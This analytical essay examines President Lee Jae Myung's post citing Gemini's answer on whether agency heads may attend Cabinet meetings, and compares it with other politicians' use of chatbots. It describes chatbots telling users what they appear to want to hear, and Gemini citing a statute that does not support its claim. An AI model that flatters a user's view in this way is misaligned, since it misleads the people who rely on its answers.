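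The scoring should treat whether the law permits attendance and whether regular attendance is wise as separate questions. Readers who don't know which prompt or account produced an answer could record its position on each. Human readers would be better than AI judges for this task. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three AI judges on the closed models' free-text answers, pairs of judges put an answer in the same political category only 40 to 58 percent of the time.

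A careful test could show that Gemini agrees more with its user than with a columnist, but not that training on human ratings caused this sycophancy. Researchers would have to compare the model before and after that stage of training to establish the cause, and only Google can do so.

The test would also describe Gemini only as it was on the days the testers ran it. Metaxa and Engler use the word "ephemeral" partly because nobody can go back and ask an earlier version a new question. They therefore want researchers to ask chatbots the same political questions every week and keep the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, already does this for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill to restrict abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to normal a week later. The timing does not prove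 that the debate caused the rise, but a single test would not have shown the change.

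## Should a president cite a chatbot on a question of law?

Lee defended his post on 22 October, the day after he published it. According to Yi, he said he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer. On this account, he was using Gemini to argue that the law was so plain that a chatbot anyone can use would confirm it, and that his critics had no excuse for getting it wrong.

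Sung Ki-hong, his public relations secretary, gave reporters a fuller defence the same day. Sung argued that Lee had already stated his position on live television at the Cabinet meeting of 13 October, and that the post matched those remarks. According to Segye Ilbo, Sung described the case for attendance as Lee's own belief and philosophy, not an argument he had discovered through AI. Lee had asked Gemini about constitutional and statutory provisions, then given his own view of them. Wikitree quotes Sung asking whether newspapers could accurately call this an unprecedented case of a president using an AI answer as the basis for governing.

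The dates support Sung on his main point. Lee had begun bringing agency heads to Cabinet meetings months before the post, so Gemini's answer in October cannot have been his reason for doing so.

But Lee's explanation and Sung's don't fit together well. People check a fact because they might be wrong about it, whereas Lee said that he already had the answer and wanted to show it to others. That means he was using Gemini's answer as evidence for others, which makes its reliability more important, because readers of the post had to rely on it unless they looked up the provisions themselves.

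Sung's account also doesn't explain why Lee published Gemini's opinion of his critics ("sophistry"), which is not a statement of law. If Lee only wanted to share what the law provides, he could have quoted Article 11 of the Government Organization Act and Article 8 of the Cabinet meeting regulations. That post would have been shorter, and no opponent could have produced a contrary version by asking Gemini again.

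### Did Lee hand his judgment to Gemini?

Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the Reform Party, suggested replacing the president with Gemini if he was going to govern by asking it. In a post that Segye Ilbo quotes, he added that Gemini would be an upgrade in every respect because it has no legal troubles or criminal record and doesn't swear. Lee Ki-in asked whether the president really had no better grounds for a decision than "Gemini said so", and wanted somebody to confiscate his phone.

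Sung's reply shows that this is wrong as an account of how Lee made up his mind. But Lee Ki-in also made a narrower complaint, which the dates don't rebut. According to iNews24, he asked where the president's aides had gone, leaving only the president and a chat window, and he suspected that nobody around the president was willing to tell him unwelcome things. Even a president who reaches a view on his own may need someone to test it before he publishes it.

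Gemini is a poor substitute for a good aide because chatbots tend to agree with the view their user appears to hold. Such an aide would have pointed out that the most careful critics had already accepted the president's power of supervision, and that Article 8 does not support the word "unconstitutional."

An aide may have said this and Lee ignored it. In *Stop saying these things about AI*, a column for The Korea Herald, Lim (2026) observes that Lee's framing of the exchange suggests he didn't first consult constitutional scholars or the ministries that interpret statutes, but doubts that the government really reached its decision that way. This seems right, because the government had been bringing these officials to Cabinet meetings since January and had plenty of time to take legal advice. But if Lee had proper advice, it is even stranger that he published a chatbot's answer instead.

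Jang Dong-hyeok, the PPP's leader, told his party's leadership that Lee was celebrating a victory in his own head because Gemini had agreed with him, when even People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had objected to attendance. iNews24 also quotes Jang asking whether a president should be clinging to Gemini while tenants faced a housing crisis. Jang was in a weak position to complain, having just announced Gemini's answer about Lee's trials. But he was right that the chatbot's agreement didn't answer the civic group's objection, which was about pressure on investigators, not about who supervises them.

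The Democratic Party seems to have left the defence of the chatbot to the presidential office. Yi's account quotes Lee and Sung from the government's side but nobody from the party. The arguments that Democratic lawmakers reportedly made for attendance at the National Assembly audit on 26 October don't depend on Gemini, and anyone can check them. The party's apparent silence about the post may reflect embarrassment, or its members may have thought the subject too trivial.

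### A chatbot in place of an official opinion

Segye Ilbo reported a more serious criticism on the evening of the post. Critics asked whether the president should use a private company's AI to rebut the other side in a dispute where his power of supervision was in tension with the independence of investigators, when he could have used an official legal review or an authoritative interpretation. Few people mind, though, if a president uses AI to look something up or help review a policy. The newspaper later ran an editorial headlined *AI에 물어 중수청장 국무회의 참석 옹호한 李 대통령* ("President Lee, who asked AI and defended the SCIA chief's attendance at Cabinet meetings").

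South Korea has a regular procedure for such questions. An agency that is unsure what a statute means first asks the ministry that administers it, which for the Government Organization Act is the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. If doubt remains, the question can go to the Ministry of Government Legislation, or to the Justice Ministry when it concerns civil, commercial or criminal law. The answer is called an authoritative interpretation (*yugwon haeseok*). Officials normally follow it, but it does not bind the courts, and the Constitutional Court has final authority over what the Constitution requires.

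If Lee had sought an official interpretation, the lawyers would very probably have confirmed that he may invite the two agency heads, though not that he must. He would have had better support than Gemini gave him, but for a more modest claim.

His critics could fairly question the independence of such an opinion, because the president appoints the ministers whose staff would write it. But an official has to put a ministry's name to it, lawmakers can question the minister about it, and opponents can quote it against the government when it later becomes inconvenient. Nobody at Google answers to the National Assembly for what Gemini wrote about Article 12(4). Lim similarly argues that a plausible answer cannot take on the accountability that comes with a political decision.

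A president does not need a formal opinion every time he talks about the law, and criticism that implies otherwise goes too far. Presidents argue about their powers in speeches and interviews, and Lee was entitled to do so on 13 October without attaching a memorandum. He needed firmer support on 21 October because he was telling the public that the opposing position defied the Constitution, not just explaining his own.

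### Yoo Seong-min's objection to asking

Yoo Seong-min, a former PPP lawmaker, wrote on Facebook on 21 October that it was "not normal" for a president who had been a lawyer to ask AI about the legal question at all. He joked that Gemini might soon get its own seat at Cabinet meetings, according to Pressian's *李대통령 '제미나이' 인용 SNS에…유승민 "정상 아니다"* (2026).

This is the weakest objection. Lawyers look things up constantly, and it is sensible for them to use a chatbot to find the right article if they then read it. Lim, who criticises Lee harshly, calls AI useful for summarising piles of documents and finding relevant clauses in seconds. If Lee had asked Gemini which rules govern attendance and then read the Cabinet meeting regulations, he would have been better informed than he was on 13 October, when he gave wrong numbers for two articles.

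Lee's legal training does count against him in another way, because a former lawyer could have seen at a glance that Gemini had cited Article 12(4) wrongly. A president without that training would have had a somewhat better excuse for trusting the citation.

Yoo also mixed the question of whether Lee should have cited Gemini with the question of whether these officials should attend Cabinet meetings. In the same post, he argued that governments kept them out to protect the independence and neutrality of investigations, and that even the military dictatorships had done so. That argument has no bearing on Lee's use of Gemini. It also isn't especially strong, since few South Koreans would consider the dictatorships a model of how to treat prosecutors. If anything, the example helps Lee's side, which argued that keeping prosecutors away from the Cabinet had not made them independent.

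Lee Ki-in asked whether the president really needed Gemini to tell him something that was common sense. Sung's defence was that the answer was so obvious that even an AI could confirm it. Both men thought the question too easy to need a chatbot, but they had opposite answers in mind, mostly because they were answering different questions. Sung meant that the president supervises the agencies, and Lee Ki-in meant that investigators shouldn't have to worry about displeasing the president.

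### What Lee told Demis Hassabis

Lee Jun-seok also used the president's April remark to Demis Hassabis that Gemini sometimes missed the question against him. According to Segye Ilbo, the lawmaker complained that the president was now citing Gemini as a basis for his rule only months after chiding it for its odd answers.

People can use a source they know to be imperfect without contradicting themselves, and they do so every day with newspapers and colleagues. The remark could even help Lee, because it suggests that he doesn't treat Gemini as infallible, which fits his claim that he had made up his mind without it.

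Lee had complained to the head of the laboratory about Gemini's answers, so he cannot claim he didn't know that they need checking. He either did not check this one or missed the mistake. An answer that misses the question is easier to catch than a false citation, though, because the user can see that the reply is about something else, while a wrong article number looks just like a right one.

The answer Lee posted also had the fault he had described to Hassabis, since it responded to a concern about investigators by describing the president's powers. He may have missed this because it was the reply he wanted to give.

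### How far the matter was one of "legal facts"

Sung's defence depends on the claim that Lee was checking facts about the law, which reasonably describes part of the post. Whether Article 11(1) gives the president power over agency heads is a question of fact in the ordinary sense, because anyone can read the Act. Deciding whether the regulations allow him to invite agency heads takes a little more interpretation, but competent lawyers would rarely disagree.

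No article addresses whether it would be unconstitutional to leave them out, so a lawyer has to argue the point, and other lawyers can reject the argument. Presenting the conclusion as something a chatbot can confirm leaves out that argument.

The presidential office partly conceded this when it said the phrase "unconstitutional obstinacy" was Lee's own. His strongest accusation therefore had no support from the source named in his heading.

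Lim thinks Lee owed his critics a serious reply based on statutory interpretation, verified facts and a fair account of their strongest arguments. The posts Lee wrote himself that day came reasonably close.

A reporter's small test shows that Gemini can treat the same law differently. On the day of the post, the reporter asked it how to view the two agency heads' attendance under the Constitution and the Government Organization Act, according to HuffPost Korea's *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박* (2026). Gemini cited the Act and the principle of responsible administration in favour of attendance, and the risk to the neutrality and independence of investigations and prosecutions against it.

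The reporter then restarted Gemini and asked the same question again. This time the answer was firmly against attendance. According to the answer, the practice dangerously blurred the line between governing and investigative bodies and could become a back door for directing investigators. It also gave as Gemini's own view that attendance by the SCIA chief was close to a poison pill for the agency's political independence, presented in plausible terms of efficiency and communication.

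Gemini gave the reporter two different verdicts, even though the Act had not changed between attempts. This is what one would expect if the verdict is a judgment that Gemini does not make consistently. Two answers to one reporter can't establish how often this happens, and stored information about the account could have affected them. The experiment also weakens the case that Lee must have asked a loaded question, because the reporter's wording was neutral and the second answer was still about as one-sided as the one Lee posted.

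### How accurate chatbots are on the law

Research gives reasons for caution even on questions with a definite answer. In a 2025 experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, leading models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same legal question again. The experiment was designed to measure stability, but it also has implications for accuracy. Only one party should have won each case, so a model that named both on different attempts must have been wrong at least once.

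In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put questions about American law to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. They counted both false statements about the law and claims that a cited source does not support as hallucinations. Gemini's use of Article 12(4) would count as the second kind.

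Those figures come from older systems, and neither study tested Korean statutes. The Gemini of October 2026 is much more capable and can search for the text of a law before answering. Its error rate on a simple question about a Korean statute is probably much lower.

Even if a chatbot rarely gets a citation wrong, an answer with several citations can have a fairly high chance of containing an error. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 95 percent of its citations right and that its errors are independent. An answer with three citations, about as many as newspapers quoted from Lee's, would contain at least one mistake about 14 percent of the time. A user who regularly posts such answers will soon publish a false citation.

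A chatbot's average accuracy matters less to a president than how hard its answer is to check. If checking took a team of lawyers a month, it would be important to know whether the chatbot is right 80 or 99 percent of the time. But Lee could have checked Gemini's answer by reading a few short provisions that the government publishes for free, so he had little to gain by relying on its accuracy, however good it was.

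### South Korea's rules for officials

South Korean officials have had guidance on chatbots since June 2023, when the National Intelligence Service, which oversees the cybersecurity of public bodies, issued security guidelines on generative AI. Under the basic rules, staff should not enter non-public or personal information and should recheck the chatbot's output for accuracy, ethics and suitability.

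The guidelines are mainly about leaks, and Lee's post looks harmless in that respect. A question about published statutes reveals no secrets, unless he added something confidential to the prompt. The relevant instruction here is to recheck, which is sound advice for anyone who repeats a chatbot's answer in public. The false citation suggests that Lee did not follow it.

It is less clear whether the guidelines formally cover the post. They are addressed to public institutions and their staff's work, and Lee wrote on his own X account. But he was defending a decision he had made as president, and his office explained the post at an official briefing the next day, so calling it private would be artificial. The guidelines would also be hard to enforce against a president, because they rely on superiors to correct civil servants and he has no superior.

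South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to tell users about it and to label what it produces, but it places no similar duty on a person who copies an answer into a post. Lee named Gemini in his heading, which the Act didn't require, but he didn't mark where the chatbot's words ended and his own began.

Sung's position was that Lee had done nothing wrong, so it is unsurprising that reports of the briefing mention no new rule on how the president would use or cite AI. A useful rule would require a government lawyer to check every provision in a chatbot's answer before the president cites it on a question of law, and would require his office to publish the prompt and the full answer. Lee could adopt this rule without legislation. A lawyer would have caught the mistake about Article 12(4) within minutes,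 and the rule might well have led Lee to quote the regulations instead.

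## How other politicians' use of chatbots was received

Lee was not the first politician to face criticism over a chatbot. The table compares his case with five others from 2025 and 2026. Four of the politicians had consulted a chatbot privately, and the fifth's staff had used one to draft a document. None of the five had published a chatbot's answer as proof that they were right.

| Politician | What the chatbot was for | How the use became known | What the public saw |
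|---|---|---|---|
| Ulf Kristersson, Swedish prime minister | Second opinions | He told a newspaper (August 2025) | No prompts or answers |
| Peter Kyle, UK technology secretary | Definitions, publicity, a policy question | A freedom of information request (March 2025) | Seven prompts with their answers |
| Donald Trump, US president | Reportedly, questions about his presidency and Venezuela | He admitted using AI (September 2026), and an official later described one session | A paraphrase of one answer |
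| Tommy Tuberville, US senator | Learning about health programmes | He told a newspaper (August 2026) | No prompts or answers |
| Anna Paulina Luna, US representative | Drafting by her staff | Her office left a chatbot's label in a document (June 2026) | The answer, by accident |
| Lee Jae Myung | Support for a legal argument | He posted it (October 2026) | An edited answer, no prompt |

### Private advice: Kristersson, Tuberville and Trump

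Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens Industri, in an interview published on 3 August 2025, that he used AI quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes his examples, including asking what others had done and whether to think "the complete opposite". The second question invites disagreement, so it is a sensible one to ask a chatbot that tends to agree with its user, and the answer Lee published did agree with him.

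Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, used the line as the headline of *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, its summary of a report in The Guardian. The argument is weak, since Swedes didn't vote for Kristersson's advisers either. Dignum's better point was that a leader who relies on AI for simple things may grow overconfident in it. Kristersson had described his questions only in general terms, so nobody could check whether this applied to him.

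The prime minister's spokesperson addressed a different concern by saying that no sensitive information went into the chatbot. But questions can be revealing even when they contain no secrets. If a prime minister repeatedly asks how other countries abolished a certain tax, the company that runs the chatbot could guess what his government is considering.

Tuberville, a Republican from Alabama who was running for governor, was just as open, telling The Washington Post that he talks aloud with ChatGPT on long drives across the state. He asks it about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older people and for people on low incomes. He compared it to talking to an expert and added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct." The caveat is right, but he can't check a figure while driving, and he may remember it long after forgetting its source.

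The news site Raw Story covered the interview under a misleading headline, *Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT how to vote during long Alabama drives* (2026). Tuberville had described using a chatbot to learn about a subject, which is much easier to defend than letting it decide his vote. Nothing in the article supports the headline's claim that he asked it how to vote.

Trump was less forthcoming when reporters asked about his own use of AI on his flight home from Ireland on 13 September 2026. He said he used it but, when asked how, replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." His social media accounts have carried AI-generated pictures of him as a pope and a king, as Han notes, so he was not shy about the technology in general. His refusal drew ridicule, according to Raw Story's *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires* (2026).

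Less than three weeks later, Cortellessa (2026) reported in *What Trump Has Built*, a profile for Time, that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, while Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. Goddard (2026) quotes the passage in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok called Maduro repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and he reportedly thought Grok was ingenious.

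The forecast got too much credit, because it was easy to predict that some people would celebrate, as they nearly always do when an unpopular ruler falls. The harder questions were whether the raid was lawful and who would govern afterwards. The quoted passage doesn't show whether Trump asked about either. It also doesn't show that Grok influenced the decision, since he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats.

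The story also rests on thin sourcing. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that the sources were anonymous and that Time printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) went further than the passage Goddard quotes, describing Trump as leaning heavily on Grok to shape decisions and his advisers as alarmed. One long session with Grok while Musk, its owner, was in the building is not enough to show that Trump regularly relies on it.

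If the account is accurate, though, Trump's use of a chatbot was more serious than Lee's, because he was asking about a military operation he had not yet ordered, while Lee was defending a practice he had started months before. But Lee's opponents had a text to criticize the same morning, and Americans learned of Trump's question nine months after the raid.

### Peter Kyle's seven questions

The fullest record of a politician's chatbot use comes from Britain and concerns Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In January 2025, New Scientist magazine requested his entire ChatGPT history under the Freedom of Information Act. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused on 11 February, according to its *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The history included personal prompts, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses,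 AI and podcasts*. The same day, New Scientist asked for only the prompts Kyle had written in his official capacity, and the department agreed.

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) is rather dull, which is to Kyle's credit. He asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience and which of them had the most listeners. He also asked twice what "digital inclusion" means and requested simple explanations of antimatter and quantum. A science minister with no scientific training ought to ask such questions, and a chatbot is a reasonable place to start.

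Kyle's one question about policy, why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, deserved more care. ChatGPT gave him ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills and resistance to change. The list sounds plausible, but it has no figures or sources and doesn't show which reasons matter most. It includes a lack of government support, and the suggested remedies include grants and subsidies. A minister who took this to a meeting would be repeating a guess about his own department's work. The question also assumed that adoption was slow, so ChatGPT explained the slowness without asking what Kyle was comparing it with.

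Outsiders can make this criticism only because they have the prompt. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, software developer Willison (2025) similarly used one of Kyle's questions as an example of a poorly considered prompt and offered advice on doing better. This was more useful to Kyle than mockery, and nobody could have done the same for Lee without his prompt. However, the release of Kyle's conversations omits their dates and the model he used.

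New Scientist believed its request was the first test of whether such laws cover conversations with a chatbot. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* reports that British ministers' search histories had stayed private because a search was held not to produce new information. A chatbot writes new text, so that reasoning did not protect Kyle. The distinction is awkward because typing "what is antimatter" into a search engine is nearly the same as asking a chatbot.

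A data expert quoted by City AM was surprised by the release and thought it could set a precedent across government. On 10 April 2025, however, the department confirmed that it held chatbot records covered by a request about four of its other ministers but withheld them (DSIT, 2025). Kyle suffered no lasting harm and became business secretary that September.

### Drafting by Luna's staff

In June 2026, the office of Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill that still contained the words "Claude responded" and a stray timestamp, 11:25 AM. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic. The document spread online, and critics called the office incompetent, according to Raw Story's *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills* (2026). Luna replied that most staff use AI, and later told The Washington Post that she prefers Grok but her staffer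 likes Claude.

She was probably right that chatbot use is common. The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides and found that they used chatbots for speeches, constituents' letters, hearing questions and amendments, often under rules that almost nobody followed. Both chambers allow chatbots for official work, and the House had bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot.

Politicians' use of chatbots is common, but it can still be careless. The stray label was harmless in itself, but it showed that nobody had read the summary properly before submitting it. That is a fair criticism of any document, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. If an aide had deleted the label without reading the rest, nobody outside the office would have known that the summary hadn't been checked.

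This kind of exposure therefore reveals clumsy copying but not bad drafting. Lawyers in the House office that prepares legislation see more of the bad drafting. In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Stan (2026) reports that they found repairing an AI-drafted bill took longer than writing one. Luna's case is also the least like Lee's of the five, since nobody in her office cited Claude's authorship of the summary as evidence that the amendment was sound.

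### Was Lee's post unprecedented?

Korean newspapers treated it as unprecedented for a head of state to present an AI answer as a basis for governing. According to Segye Ilbo, Sung Ki-hong objected to the claim that Lee leaned on AI to govern. He could be right even if Lee was the first leader to cite a chatbot in this way.

Lee was not the first head of government to use a chatbot, or to do so in public. Kristersson had talked about using one 14 months earlier. In May 2023 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, gave parliament a speech partly written by ChatGPT, then said so to show what the technology could do and why it worried her. She did not ask anyone to believe a claim because ChatGPT had made it.

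It is unclear whether Lee was the first head of government to cite a chatbot as an authority. Neither Kristersson nor Trump is known to have done so in the episodes described here, but other leaders may have, since leaders post constantly in dozens of languages and anyone on X can publicly ask Grok a question and share the reply. Lee is more likely to have been the first leader to use a chatbot's answer to call opponents' views unconstitutional, but confirming that would also require a proper search.

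Lee's citation of Article 12(4) was wrong whether or not another president had used a chatbot in the same way in 2025.

### Does criticism teach politicians to hide it?

Lee could have posted the same argument without the heading "I asked Gemini". Critics would then have argued about the Cabinet and the law, and he would have avoided a week of jokes about being replaced by a chatbot. Other politicians could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose their use of chatbots.

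The incentive to hide chatbot use is stronger when exposure is less likely. Suppose a politician who admits to using a chatbot always gets one bad week of coverage, while one who is caught hiding it gets three. Hiding it is then the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a private conversation on a personal phone, the chance is probably far lower. Kyle's records came out because a magazine asked twice, Luna's text came out because an aide was careless, and Trump's session came out because someone in the room talked.

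Being caught may not do a politician much more harm than being candid. Trump drew some mockery for refusing to answer, but Tuberville answered the same sort of question openly and got a false headline. Luna said, in effect, that everybody does it, and carried on. These are only a few cases, and party loyalty and the seriousness of each use also affected the reaction, so they can't show that candour generally does more harm, but they give a cautious press adviser little reason to recommend it.

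Critics would discourage openness less if they were choosier about what they attack. Yoo Seong-min's complaint that it was "not normal" for Lee to consult AI at all would apply equally to a president who asked a careful question and checked the answer, and the obvious way to avoid it is to hide the use of AI. The complaint that Lee left out his prompt encourages openness, because he could meet it by publishing more. Pointing out a false citation doesn't discourage openness either, because a politician can avoid that criticism by reading the statute first.

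Some chatbot use should arguably stay private. Ministers need to ask basic questions, and Kyle might not have asked what antimatter is if he had expected a magazine to publish the question. An official who fears publication will either stay ignorant or switch to a personal account, where his department keeps no record. Kristersson's request for the opposite view is also easier to make in private, since the opposition could use a published list of arguments against his own policy.

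That protection makes sense for learning and for testing an idea. The case for it is weaker when a chatbot's answer feeds into a decision to use force, as Trump's may have done. A reasonable compromise there would be a confidential record that investigators could examine later. There is no case for protection once a politician publicly cites the answer as evidence. Kyle's disclosure, made under legal pressure, gave readers a better record than Lee's voluntary one.
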